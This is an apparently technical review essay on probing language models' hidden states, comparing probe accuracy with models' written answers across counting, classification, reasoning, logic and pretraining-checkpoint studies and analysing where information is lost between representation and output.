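They trained a linear probe with 20 classes, one per count, on 1,000 labelled clips. It used the same hidden state as the model's own readout. Both test sets contained each count equally often:

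| Model and clips | Average error, answer | Average error, probe | Within one, answer | Within one, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B, exercise | 3.91 | 2.49 | 37.9% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, exercise | 7.88 | 3.05 | 24.2% | 44.7% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B, synthetic | 7.75 | 0.62 | 16.1% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, synthetic | 7.77 | 0.59 | 17.5% | 92.5% |

Three of the four sets of answers have a larger average error than always answering 10, which would give an average error of 5.0 and be within one of the truth 15% of the time. The answers cluster on a few numbers instead of following the count, with 10 making up 13.7% of them and 12 another 7.6%. Khoshnoodi and Bargal also compared only the words "one" to "twenty", so that every number was a single token. Qwen then answered "fifteen" and Cosmos "eighteen", whatever the clip showed.

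The synthetic clips give the largest gap between probe and answers, but they are weak evidence that the model had counted. Under the study's settings, both models received about 16 frames of each four-second clip. If a disc flashes 20 times, there is less than one frame per flash, so nobody could count the flashes from those frames. Different flash rates still leave different patterns across the frames, and a probe trained with labels can learn which pattern goes with which number. A model without the labels cannot make that connection. This would explain why, for counts of 14 or more, the probe was within one over 90% of the time and the answers never were.

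The exercise clips are better evidence, at least for Cosmos, which received a median of 57 frames per clip. Longer clips tend to contain more repetitions, but after Khoshnoodi and Bargal removed the effect of duration, the probe's predictions still had a correlation of 0.71 with the true count, compared with 0.33 for the answers. The probe's advantage was largest for counts of 14 to 20, where its predictions were within one of the true count for 45.6% of clips, compared with 19.4% for the answers. It had no advantage for counts of 7 to 13 (39.7% against 40.7%).

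A probe after the first of Cosmos's 36 layers had an average error of 2.91, close to the 2.49 after the last. Much of the information the probe uses therefore seems to come from the video features, before the language model has done much processing. It is doubtful whether this information should be called a count.

### What a request calls for

The probes in *Structured but Silent* classify users' requests by whether fulfilling them needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or comparison, and whether it changes something in the world. A request to find this month's largest utility bill and pay it has all three properties, while a request for the element with the symbol Fe has none.

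Linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three properties right for 94.0% of 920 test requests. When the model was given a definition of the categories and four examples, its written classification got all three right for 68.0%. The probes were fully right where the written classification was not on 29.6% of requests, and the reverse was true on 3.6%. In three other models of similar size, the probes were more accurate by 25 to 38 percentage points.

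However, the probes were trained on 1,600 labelled requests. A simple classifier trained on the same labels, using only short sequences of words and letters and no language model, reached 86.0%, 18 points above Llama's written classification. So perhaps two thirds of the 26-point gap between the probes and Llama's written classification comes from learning how the researchers label requests.

The results for individual properties fit this explanation. For changes in the world, the instructions gave a clear rule, to go by the verbs in the request, and the written classification was nearly as accurate as the probe (98.0% against 99.2%). For outside information, the written classification was 78.8% accurate and the probe 97.3%. The researchers had to draw a line between facts a model should know and facts it should look up, and four examples do not show where they drew it.

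The misleadingly phrased requests showed that the hidden states contain more than the wording. But the probes got all three properties right for only 60.5% of these requests, compared with at most 38.6% for the text classifiers. *Structured but Silent* compares probes with written classifications only on the ordinary test set, so the comparison leaves out the misleadingly phrased requests, which are the most informative.

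### Answers before the reasoning is finished

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For these models, researchers usually train the probe to predict the model's own final answer, right or wrong. If the probe succeeds early in the chain of thought, the hidden states contained the answer before the text did.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tests this at the last token before the reasoning starts, which is the colon in "Let's think step by step:". Its probe is the average hidden state for training questions that the model later answered yes, minus the average for those it answered no. A new question's score is the cosine similarity between its hidden state and this difference.

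*Reasoning Theater* (2026) applies probes while the model is writing its reasoning. The probes pool the hidden states of many tokens and learn how much weight to give each. In multiple-choice tests of DeepSeek-R1, they predicted the final answer well before the reasoning ended. In one case, the probe was confident from the first step, while the model wrote that it needed to recall what a term meant. The probe's confidence also matched its accuracy well, so a program can stop the reasoning once the confidence passes a threshold and avoid generating the remaining tokens.

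*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) describes another possible source of such a signal. A model often mentions several candidate answers in its reasoning, and just before it writes each one, its hidden state must contain the information needed to write it. A probe could therefore be detecting the next word instead of a decision.

In one experiment to separate the candidate a model is about to name from its final answer, Qwen3.5-4B worked on puzzles with several candidates. Its hidden state was recorded just before it first named a wrong candidate, and before the right one had appeared. A probe trained on these states to predict the candidate about to appear was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing. A probe trained on the same states to predict the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, hardly better than guessing (18.6%). Sixteen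 tokens before the model wrote its conclusion, the final answer still could not be read from the hidden state, but one token before, the probe was right 85.7% of the time.

Their results were different for Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions, where they used the kind of probe from *Reasoning Theater*. The probe could read both the final answer and the next letter, but its accuracy was 63 points above always guessing the most common letter for the final answer, and only 23 points above for the next letter. Before the reasoning had mentioned any option letter, accuracy for the final answer was already 40 points above that baseline.

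The model, task, probe and token positions all differ between these two experiments, so Han and colleagues cannot say which of them matters. ​

The task may explain the difference, because the puzzles take several steps. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern on them, and it did no better than chance when it had to answer without reasoning. If a model works out the answer while writing out its reasoning, a probe can't detect the answer early on.

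This probe predicts the model's answer before it appears in the text, but it would not correct the model's mistakes. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copies single hidden states from the middle of the reasoning into a run in which the model answers immediately. On average, 17% of the states from Llama 3.1 8B and 28% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B were each enough to produce the answer. Most of the states therefore did not supply the solution in a form that the direct run could use.

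### When the answer beats the probe

*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) found the opposite. Agarwal trained Llama 3.1 8B to leave garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar out of its recipes. He then trained probes on 900 dishes to predict, from a hidden state at the end of the prompt, which of the five ingredients would be missing from the recipe that followed. He tested the probes on 100 other dishes.

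| Prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common outcome for each ingredient | 77.4% |
| Best linear probe (layer 24) | 81.6% |
| Best probe overall, a small neural network (layer 24) | 83.8% |
| The model's own report of what it would use | 87.8% |

The model's report has an advantage over the probe. When the model lists the ingredients it would use, it does almost the same task as writing the recipe, while the probe gets one hidden state from before the list. The probe also has few training examples for 4,096 dimensions, which may be why the linear probe on the final layer scored only 68.4%, below the simple baseline.

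When Agarwal instead asked for ingredients that a traditional chef would use but the model would avoid, the trained models named fewer than 0.2 of the five on average. Someone who tried only this prompt would have concluded that the model could not report what the probe could read.

The probe's lead of 6.4 points over the simple baseline may have little to do with the training. Nearly all of the lead came from soy sauce and sugar, whose use varies most between cuisines, and an ingredient can be missing because the dish never contains it rather than because the model learned to avoid it. The published rates are also inconsistent. A model that leaves all five ingredients out of about 90% of its recipes must leave out garlic at least that often, but garlic was missing from only 19% of the recipes in the probe data. The labels may therefore reflect ordinary cooking more than a learned constraint.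 The report and the probe were predicting the same outcomes, though, so the comparison between them is still valid.

### What distinguishes the cases

How much more accurate a probe is than the model's answers depends heavily on how bad those answers are. Llama-2 copied a position, Qwen3-VL tended to answer "fifteen", and Llama 3 repeated a few values for unfamiliar statistics. Such answers hardly vary with the question, so even a mediocre probe will be much more accurate. In the recipe study, the answers varied with the dish and were more accurate than the probe.

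What a probe can learn from its labels also matters. For the requests, it learns the researchers' definitions, and for the economic statistics, it learns a way of combining what the model represents about a place. For the synthetic videos, it probably learns which pattern of frames belongs to which number. Comparing two numbers leaves much less to learn, because the question is unambiguous and the models can already answer it when both numbers are in the same notation. This makes the number study the clearest case of information that is in the model but missing from its answers. In that study, the researchers also trained the model's answers on the same labels as the probe, which removed most of the gap between the two.

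## Where is the information lost on the way to the answer?

Comparing a probe with the written answer shows only how much information is lost in total. The loss can happen at three places. A distinction that is clear in a middle layer may fade in the later layers, before the last hidden state. The last hidden state may contain the distinction, but the readout may not carry it into the margin between the answer tokens. The margin may also vary with the truth, but decoding may still produce the same word every time.

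Someone who sees only the model's token scores can recover information lost in decoding, but they would need the earlier hidden states to recover information lost in the later layers.

The later layers often seem to lose little information. In Fedzechkina and colleagues' image study, the best probes used a middle layer, but probes on the last layer were usually about as good. In Villuri and colleagues' logic test, the probe's AUC levelled off at 0.95 to 0.96 from layer 16 on. Agarwal's recipe study may be an exception, since his linear probe did much worse at the final layer than at layer 24, but it was trained on few examples.

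### The full set of logits still contains the hidden state

For a vocabulary of V tokens and a hidden state of D numbers, the readout computes all the logits at once:

ℓ = W h

Here h is the last hidden state after rescaling, and W has V rows and D columns. V is usually much larger than D, say 100,000 against 4,096. If the columns of W are linearly independent, W has rank D. Different states then always produce different sets of logits, and anyone who has W can compute the state from them:

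h = (WᵀW)⁻¹ Wᵀ ℓ

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) point out in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that the logits can fill a space of at most D dimensions, where D is the size of the hidden state. They collected the outputs of several models and found that the independent directions in them dropped off sharply at the known value of D. A readout of much lower rank would have produced an earlier drop, so this is good evidence that real readouts preserve the whole state.

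Turning logits into probabilities removes one number, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The differences survive:

log P(v) − log P(u) = h · (w_v − w_u)

The log-probabilities of D + 1 tokens give D such differences. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) prove in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* that these differences determine the hidden state up to a linear transformation if the chosen rows are independent enough. In practice some rows are nearly redundant, so the researchers used 100 extra tokens.

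In the two-dimensional example, two tokens are too few to recover the state, but three are enough. The YES row was (0.5, 1) and the NO row was (0, 0), so the state (1, 3) had a margin of 3.5. The states (−1, 4) and (5, 1) have the same margin. Suppose the vocabulary also contains MAYBE, with the row (1, 0). Its logit minus the NO logit is the first coordinate, 1. Subtracting half of that from 3.5 gives the second coordinate, 3.

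Santoso, Fadil and colleagues (2026) state in *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* that a change in the hidden state does not affect the probabilities of K tokens if it shifts all K logits by the same amount. At most K − 1 independent directions can therefore affect those probabilities. With only YES and NO, this is one direction out of 4,096.

(The "softmax bottleneck" is a different limit. As Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, describe it, a model cannot express every possible distribution over its vocabulary, because all the logits come from only D numbers. Recovering the state does not require that it could.)

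It follows that any linear probe on the last hidden state is also a weighted sum of logits:

w · h = (W (WᵀW)⁻¹ w) · ℓ

A user who could see the log-probabilities of all tokens could therefore train the same probe without access to the model's internal states. The loss at the readout comes from looking at only a few tokens. Gekhman and colleagues' definition of hidden knowledge lets external scores use token probabilities, so, taken literally, it counts the scores of every linear probe on the last hidden state as external.

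### What a few logits retain

How many tokens are enough in practice? Fedzechkina and colleagues asked three models whether a described object was in a picture and recorded the logits for the first word of the answer. They then trained linear probes on growing sets of the highest logits. These are the results for Llama-3.2-11B on four properties of the object in question:

| Input to the probe | Colour | Shape | Material | Size |
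|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 12% | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 logits, for yes and no | 14% | 37% | 51% | 55% |
| All spellings of yes and no (10 to 13 logits) | 29% | 53% | 57% | 63% |
| About 40 logits | 60% | 90% | 60% | 67% |
| About 200 logits | 78% | 100% | 72% | 77% |
| About 600 logits | 78% | 100% | 76% | 81% |
| Hidden state at the best layer | 78% | 100% | 78% | 83% |

The paper describes the hidden-state results for colour, material and size as near the ceiling, but they are lower than that suggests. Still, about 600 logits retain nearly everything that the probe finds in the hidden state, even though the hidden state has far more than 600 dimensions. This does not follow from the rank argument alone.

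The probes recovered these properties more accurately when the question mentioned them, as when it asked about a blue sphere, but they also recovered properties it did not mention. Fedzechkina and colleagues then simulated a commercial interface that returns only the 20 highest scores for each answer. Accuracy fell to 36% for colour and 62% for shape, still well above guessing.

They also blurred the pictures or added noise, which made the models switch from yes to no. Because this changes the answer, they expected the top two logits to retain the information, and they write that they do with high accuracy. But for the synthetic pictures, predicting the noise level from the two logits reduced the squared error only from 1.00 to between 0.77 and 0.78, while predicting it from the hidden states reduced the error to 0.01. A low margin can mean that the picture is noisy or that the object is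 absent, and it is hard to tell which from two numbers.

The study shows how much someone misses by looking at only two tokens, but not whether a model loses the answer itself.

### Three readouts of the same hidden states

In the two-dimensional example, true statements had the state (1, 3) and false ones (−1, 3). We can keep both states and the NO row and change only the YES row:

| YES row | Margin, true | Margin, false | AUC of the margin | Correct answers after subtracting 3 |
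|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 of 2 |
| (−0.5, 1) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 of 2 |

The greedy answer is YES in all six cases, and a probe with weights (1, 0) is right in all six, so nobody could distinguish the three readouts using only the text and the probe.

With the row (0.5, 1), the information reaches the margin and is lost only in decoding, so subtracting 3 from the margin corrects the answers. With (0, 1), the two margins are equal, so no threshold can separate them. With (−0.5, 1), the margin separates the statements but in the wrong order. Moving the threshold to 3 then makes both answers wrong, and reversing the sign corrects them.

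### A small model that always answers YES

Villuri and colleagues designed their logic test to tell such cases apart. They started from 30 patterns of logical proof with 8 to 16 steps and used a version of each in 20 subject areas, such as software testing. This gave 600 sets of premises, each with a valid conclusion and a foil. They made 527 of the foils by only turning an affirmative statement into a negative one or the reverse, and the others by exchanging names or swapping parts of the sentence.

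Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model tested, always answered YES. It did the same for 503 further foils that a program generated by fixed rules. Changing the order in which the prompt offered the two options made no difference.

They trained the probe on 29 of the 30 proof patterns and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every pattern. They chose the layer using only the training patterns, and it was layer 18 each time.

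The margin ranked the conclusions only somewhat worse than the probe did, so most of the information had reached the margin. The model never answered NO because all 1,200 margins were above zero. Their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, and if they followed a normal curve, only about two in a million would fall below it.

Villuri and colleagues then fitted only a new threshold for the margin, again on 29 patterns at a time. The threshold was about 2.93, and it raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%. They got the same accuracy without individual labels by placing the threshold at the median margin. This worked because exactly half of the conclusions were valid, a proportion that a user would not normally know.

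If the average margin is close to the fitted threshold, the margins have a standard deviation of about 2.93/4.6, or 0.64. Combined with the d' of 1.72 that Villuri and colleagues report between the two classes, this implies an average margin of about 3.3 for valid conclusions and 2.5 for foils, close to the first row of the two-dimensional example. If sampling were restricted to YES and NO, the model would therefore answer NO to foils roughly twice as often as to valid conclusions, though rarely to either.

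We can also work out how much accuracy each place of loss costs. If the scores of both classes follow normal curves of equal width, the best threshold gives an accuracy of

Φ(d'/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of the standard normal curve below x. The margin's AUC of 0.887 corresponds to a d' of 1.71 and a best accuracy of 80%. The probe's AUC of 0.964 corresponds to a d' of 2.54 and 90%. The measured accuracies were 81.0% and 89.8%. Of the 40 points between the model's answers and the probe, the misplaced threshold therefore accounts for 31, and the margin's weaker ranking for about 9.

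However, part of the probe's signal comes from the conclusion alone, not from its logical relation to the premises. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the prompt, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.817. It reached 0.828 with the premises of a different problem and 0.962 with the right premises. Many negated sentences sound less plausible, and for those the conclusion alone gave 0.933. The best evidence that the model relates conclusions to premises comes from foils that use the same words but swap the roles of two things. For these foils, the AUC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. These results do not affect the finding about the threshold, but calling the signal a judgement of validity overstates it.

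### Larger models

The misplaced threshold disappeared in larger models of the same family:

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free text | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced choice | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, margin with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Share of margins above zero | 100% | 46.5% | 53.1% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
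| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

At 4 billion parameters the margins were already centred near zero, so fitting a threshold barely helped. The 8-billion-parameter model did worse than the 4-billion one in free text because it wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 responses. It was right on 93.7% of the rest. This loss also occurs in decoding, but moving a threshold cannot fix it. Instead, the program has to compare the YES and NO logits directly rather than wait for the model to write one of the words.

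In the larger models, the probe has a slightly higher AUC than the margin, so a little information still fails to reach the margin, although the 95% intervals for the difference barely exclude zero. The probe was right on 63.4% of the 82 questions that the 4-billion-parameter model got wrong.

### Worked examples and other answer words

If the threshold is the main problem, a better prompt might fix it without any fitting. Villuri and colleagues put four worked examples before each question and measured the margins of Qwen3-0.6B again, on 1,120 questions from the 28 patterns that the examples did not use:

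| | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average margin, in standard deviations | 4.64 | 0.01 |
| Share of margins above zero | 100% | 52.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.880 | 0.893 |
| Accuracy | 50.0% | 81.9% |

The examples shifted the margins to the threshold but hardly improved how well the margins rank the conclusions. They did change the order somewhat, as the rank correlation between the margins with and without the examples was 0.79, but nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from the shift. Letting the model write out its reasoning raised accuracy further, to 90.2%, perhaps because the reasoning added information that the original states did not contain.

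Villuri and colleagues also varied the prompt, testing five models with three phrasings of the question, four pairs of answer words and two orders of the options, for 120 combinations. In the 90 combinations where the answer words had a relevant meaning, accuracy fell as the margins moved further from zero, with a Spearman correlation of −0.93. Beyond about two standard deviations, accuracy was no better than guessing. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because a model whose margins are all on one side of the threshold always gives the same answer. But the margin's AUC varied much less between prompts than accuracy did. Rewording the question mostly changed the threshold offset, not the ranking.

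For the same reason, a threshold fitted on one prompt phrasing does not transfer well to others. Its accuracy was 77% to 83% on phrasings with a similar offset, but only 63% to 75% on those whose offsets differed by two standard deviations.

In the other 30 combinations, the prompt asked for an arbitrary letter, such as B if the conclusion followed and A if it did not. The larger models' margins tended to reverse. With one order of the options, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, which is as informative as 0.97 but in the wrong direction. The third row of the two-dimensional example shows this case. Fitting a threshold left the accuracy at about 50%, because a threshold can't reverse the direction. The model seems to have linked its judgement to the wrong letter.

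### Paths through a grid

In the second task, Villuri and colleagues described an ant that starts at the origin of a grid and makes several moves, such as three units left and two up. The model then had to say whether the ant was at a given position. Every false position was the true end point of another path with the same number of moves, so the answer could not be inferred from the position alone. A probe given only the position had an AUC of exactly 0.500.

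Qwen3-0.6B again always answered YES. For paths of four to six moves, the AUC was 0.538 for the margin and 0.581 for the probe, so there was little information to recover. For paths of two or three moves, it was 0.587 for the margin and 0.704 for the probe.

On these short paths, the threshold is a smaller part of the problem than in the logic test. By the normal-curve formula, the best threshold would raise accuracy from 50% to only about 56%, whereas a probe could reach about 65%. More of the information is lost before the margin than in decoding. Villuri and colleagues conclude that the dominant failure in their main test is a misplaced threshold. They are right about that test, but their second task shows that the relative size of the two losses can differ between tasks within the same model. A 1.7-billion-parameter model was closer to the logic result, with a margin AUC of 0.799, and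 the correction raised its accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

### A diagnosis from two measurements

When a model's answers are no better than guessing, Villuri and colleagues propose measuring the AUC of the margin and of a probe:

| Diagnosis | Margin | Probe | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | high | high | a new threshold or a better prompt |
| Misalignment | near 0.5 | high | access to hidden states |
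| Absence | low | low | nothing that a linear probe can supply |

The test is useful and takes little compute, but the table is incomplete. A margin with an AUC far below 0.5, as in the test with arbitrary letters, fits none of the three rows, and its sign needs to be reversed. "Misalignment" also covers losses in two places, the later layers and the readout, because the probe may use a middle layer. A second probe on the last hidden state would show which of them lost the information. If it was the readout, the logits of other tokens could help as much as the hidden states. "Absence" applies only to the kind of probe and the amount of data in the test.

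The evidence is also limited to two synthetic tasks in English and to models with at most 8 billion parameters. Villuri and colleagues did not test whether changing hidden states moves the threshold. The information loss could be divided differently for natural questions with less certain labels.

### An account based on directions

Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, locate the problem in the hidden states. They trained two linear probes on the same hidden states at the end of the prompt. The knowledge probe predicts the correct option, and the prediction probe predicts the option the model will choose. Each probe has one direction per option, and these directions span a subspace. Park and colleagues argue that models choose wrong answers because the two subspaces are misaligned.

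They also developed a correction called KAPPA. It changes the hidden state as little as possible while making the scores of the prediction probe equal to those of the knowledge probe. Leaving out the offsets, the new state is

h' = h + W_pred (W_predᵀ W_pred)⁻¹ (W_knowᵀ h − W_predᵀ h)

where the columns of each W are the directions of one probe. These are some results for Llama 3.1 8B when KAPPA changed a single layer:

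| Questions | Model's answers | Knowledge probe | Answers with KAPPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 56.7% | 76.3% | 67.8% |
| BBQ-Age (bias about age) | 59.9% | 89.1% | 73.8% |
| BBH-NLP (language and common sense) | 59.6% | 63.5% | 62.4% |
| GSM8k (school arithmetic) | 32.6% | 36.6% | 34.9% |

The probe and the model's answers were almost equally accurate on questions that mainly test knowledge, such as the science part of the MMLU exam collection. Large gaps appeared only on questions that test truthfulness and bias.

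Park and colleagues measured the angles between the two subspaces. The average angle was 60° to 80° in the middle layers and nearly 90° in the later ones, about the same as for random subspaces. Across eight sets of questions, larger angles went with more disagreement between the probe and the answers. The rank correlation was 0.976 for Llama and 0.619 for Qwen 2.5 7B, though the Qwen result could be due to chance.

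The margin can still rank statements well when the angle is large. In the two-dimensional example, the readout direction (0.5, 1) is 63° away from the probe's direction (1, 0), and its AUC is 1. With (0.1, 1), the angle would be 84° and the AUC would still be 1, because the second coordinate is the same for both statements. Similarly, in the 4-billion-parameter model of Villuri and colleagues, the readout direction was about 75° away from the difference between the average states of valid and invalid conclusions, but it separated the two classes as well as the probe's direction did.

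The correlation between angle and disagreement also results partly from how the probes are trained. If a model answers nearly every question correctly, the two probes train on nearly the same labels, so they should find similar directions. The more mistakes the model makes, the more the labels, and therefore the probes, will differ.

KAPPA's success does not show where the information is lost either, because KAPPA writes the knowledge probe's answer into the state and so repairs a misplaced threshold, a missed direction and a reversed one equally well. Suppose the prediction probe has learned the readout direction (0.5, 1). The false statement (−1, 3) then has a knowledge score of −1 and a prediction score of 2.5. KAPPA moves its state to (−2.4, 0.2), where the margin is −1 and the model answers NO. It moves the true statement's state to (0, 1), where the margin is 1 and the model answers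 YES. The procedure gives the same two margins for the readouts (0, 1) and (−0.5, 1).

A simpler test would be to add one fitted constant to the logit of each option and see how much of the gap remains. For the bias questions, the constant might have to depend on an option's meaning instead of its letter. About half of these questions lack the information needed for an answer, so the correct option is that the answer cannot be determined. Llama chose this option in only 13% to 27% of cases, and the probe in 38% to 51%. This looks like a threshold offset against one kind of answer. Such an offset could also explain why probes trained on TruthfulQA raised agreement on BBQ-Age by 5.7 points, although the two sets label their options with different symbols. Park and colleagues take this transfer as evidence that KAPPA acts on something more abstract than the answer symbols. They may be right,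 but a general preference for definite answers would also be more abstract than the symbols.

On the arithmetic questions, Qwen 2.5 7B was right 47.8% of the time when it had to choose an option at once, and the knowledge probe reached only 50.3%. When the model could write freely, without any options, it was right 91.6% of the time. Most of the information it needed was apparently not yet in the hidden state at the end of the prompt in a form that a linear probe could detect, so little could be lost in the later steps.

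Still, the threshold account has not been shown to apply to these benchmarks. Qwen3 4B had almost no gap in the logic test, where the probe's AUC was only 0.010 above the margin's. On TruthfulQA, its answers were 56.5% accurate, while the probe was 78.7% accurate. For Qwen3 14B the figures were 71.6% and 85.8%, so the gap was smaller in the larger model but still 14.2 points. Some of the gap may come from the probe's training, if correct options in TruthfulQA share features that a probe can learn from labels. The rest could come from information lost at any of the three places.

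### Why the factual gap needs another explanation

A misplaced threshold cannot account for the results of Gekhman and colleagues on factual questions, since a constant offset leaves their measure K unchanged.

An offset that differs between candidates could change the ranking. For instance, a model might be more likely to accept famous names than obscure ones, whether or not they are correct. The readout might also fail to use the relevant direction, or the later layers might lose it. Part of the gap may also come from the probe's training labels. Gekhman and colleagues used whichever layer worked best on their development data, so their comparison cannot separate these possibilities. Training a second probe on the last hidden state with the same labels would show whether the later layers are responsible.

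## When in training do representation and output come apart?

The losses described so far occur during a single run of a finished model, but the weights behind them come from training. Gaps between what a model represents and what it outputs appear in both pretraining and post-training, and post-training can close the gap on one task while widening it on another. Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training, and researchers can use them to see when a gap opens and closes. Researchers can also train small models themselves and vary the training text.

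### Facts that a model can recite but not give as answers

A model can learn a fact in a form that neither a question nor a probe can extract. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this using biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work in six sentences. One began, "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." They trained small models from scratch on the biographies alone, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people and tested them on the same questions about the other half.

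With one biography per person and the facts always in the same order, the models could recite the biographies. Given the preceding text, they predicted the first token of a fact correctly over 99% of the time. But they answered few of the test questions. More varied biographies changed this:

| Biographies per person | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One, fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
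| Five, reworded, fixed order | 41% |
| Five, same wording, sentences shuffled | 70% |
| Five, reworded and shuffled | 96.6% |

A larger model with 682 million parameters, which had read each single biography 1,350 times, also failed.

Allen-Zhu and Li then probed the last layer just before each fact. Their probes made a small adjustment to the input vectors, so they were slightly more powerful than linear ones. In the model trained on single biographies, a probe at earlier positions predicted the employer only about 2% of the time, while always guessing the most common employer would give 1.5%. At the last token before the employer, accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. After training on five reworded and shuffled biographies, a probe predicted all six facts almost perfectly from the first position, before the text had stated any of them.

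Their explanation is that a fixed order lets the model predict the employer from everything that comes before it, including the birth date and university. The model therefore doesn't have to learn to link the employer to the name alone, but a question gives only the name. Birth dates always came directly after the name, and the model answered 33% of questions about them correctly, a higher share than for the other facts.

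Here the probe and the answer both fail, whereas usually the probe succeeds and only the answer fails. The fact is in the weights, and the right lead-in brings it out, but the probe can't read it from the hidden state at the name, and the model doesn't give it in its answer. A researcher who probed only at the name would wrongly conclude that the model had never learned the fact. Gekhman and colleagues may have measured a different kind of hidden knowledge, since their probe read the hidden state after a proposed answer. A model that can't recall an employer from a person's name might still respond differently to the right company than to a wrong one once the prompt contains it.

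Two changes to the training text improved accuracy without rewording the single biographies. When the researchers mixed questions about half of the people into the training from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. In another experiment, they added five varied biographies for each of 100,000 other people, and accuracy for the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect.

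The second result suggests that such complete failure is rare in models trained on web text, which describes many people in many different ways. However, Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results from a follow-up with up to 20 million people and a model of 1 billion parameters, and they cite work by Jiang and others that confirmed them for Llama-7B, which was trained on ordinary text. These models are all small by current standards. More recently, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that leading commercial models fail to recall some facts they have stored. This fits the same pattern, but it doesn't show that uniform wording is the cause.

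### What changes when a logit changes

During pretraining, the hidden states and the readout both change, so an improvement in the answers could come from either. Between two checkpoints, the hidden state for a given prompt changes by Δh and the readout row of a token v by Δw_v. He and colleagues split the change in the token's logit into three parts:

Δℓ_v = Δh · w_v + h · Δw_v + Δh · Δw_v

The three terms are the effect of the new hidden state under the old readout, the effect of the new readout on the old hidden state, and the effect of both changing together.

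Suppose an early checkpoint has the state (1, 2) after "The keys to the cabinet" and (−1, 2) after "The key to the cabinet", where the first coordinate encodes whether the subject is plural. If the "are" row minus the "is" row is (0, −1), the margin is −2 for both prompts. The model therefore assigns "is" a higher probability than "are" in both cases, which is correct only for "The key to the cabinet". A probe with weights (1, 0) classifies both subjects correctly.

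At a later checkpoint, the states are (2, 2) and (−2, 2) and the difference between the rows is (3, −1). The margins are now 4 and −8, so both answers are correct. For the plural prompt, the margin has risen by 6. The change in the hidden state alone contributes (1, 0) · (0, −1) = 0, the change in the readout alone contributes (1, 2) · (3, 0) = 3, and the interaction between the two changes contributes (1, 0) · (3, 0) = 3.

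A readout swap multiplies the hidden states of one checkpoint by the unembedding matrix of another to isolate the readout's effect on the output. In the example, the early states with the later readout give margins of 1 and −5, which are correct for both prompts, so the early states were already good enough and only the readout needed to improve.

### The first one percent of pretraining

He and colleagues applied this to Pythia models, using 320 prompts like the one about the cabinet. At step 512 of 143,000, a probe on Pythia-6.9B predicted whether the subject was singular or plural with 93% accuracy on nouns left out of the probe's training. The model gave the correct verb a higher logit than the wrong one 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. By step 2,000, both accuracies were 100%. The probe scored 60% on the untrained model, so most of what it read at step 512 came from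 the model's training.

A slow readout can't be the whole explanation, though, because even the best readout from the other intermediate checkpoints was right only 49% of the time on the same states. If the states had already been in the form that later readouts use, swapping in one of those readouts should have helped. The hidden states probably also had to change before the model could output the right verb. The delay was also short. The model's own readout had started to improve by step 1,000, the next checkpoint in this comparison, so the data cannot show exactly how long the delay lasted.

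The evidence for a slow readout is stronger for ordinary next-token prediction, but the lag was large mainly on text of a kind that the model had rarely seen. In Pythia-1B, applying the readout from step 1,000 to hidden states from step 256 lowered the average loss by 1.50 nats, which multiplies the probability of the correct next token by about 4.5 as a geometric average. For states from step 512, the loss fell by 0.15 nats. The test text covered nine languages, and only 2.3% of its tokens were English, while Pythia had trained almost entirely on English. On the English part, the step-1,000 readout raised the loss on step-256 states by 0.73 nats, and the best alternative readout lowered it by only 0.05.

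In another swap, Pythia-1B's hidden states from step 1,000 produced the correct verb for 80.0% of the agreement prompts with the readout from that step and 92.5% with the final model's readout. The final readout changed the answer to the prompt about the keys from "is" to "are". He and colleagues then rotated the whole final readout to match the early one as closely as possible. A rotation preserves all distances and angles between the readout's rows, so the gain should have survived if it came from how the rows are arranged relative to each other. Instead, accuracy fell to 56.6%. The gain is therefore only weak evidence that the early readout was less developed than the final one.

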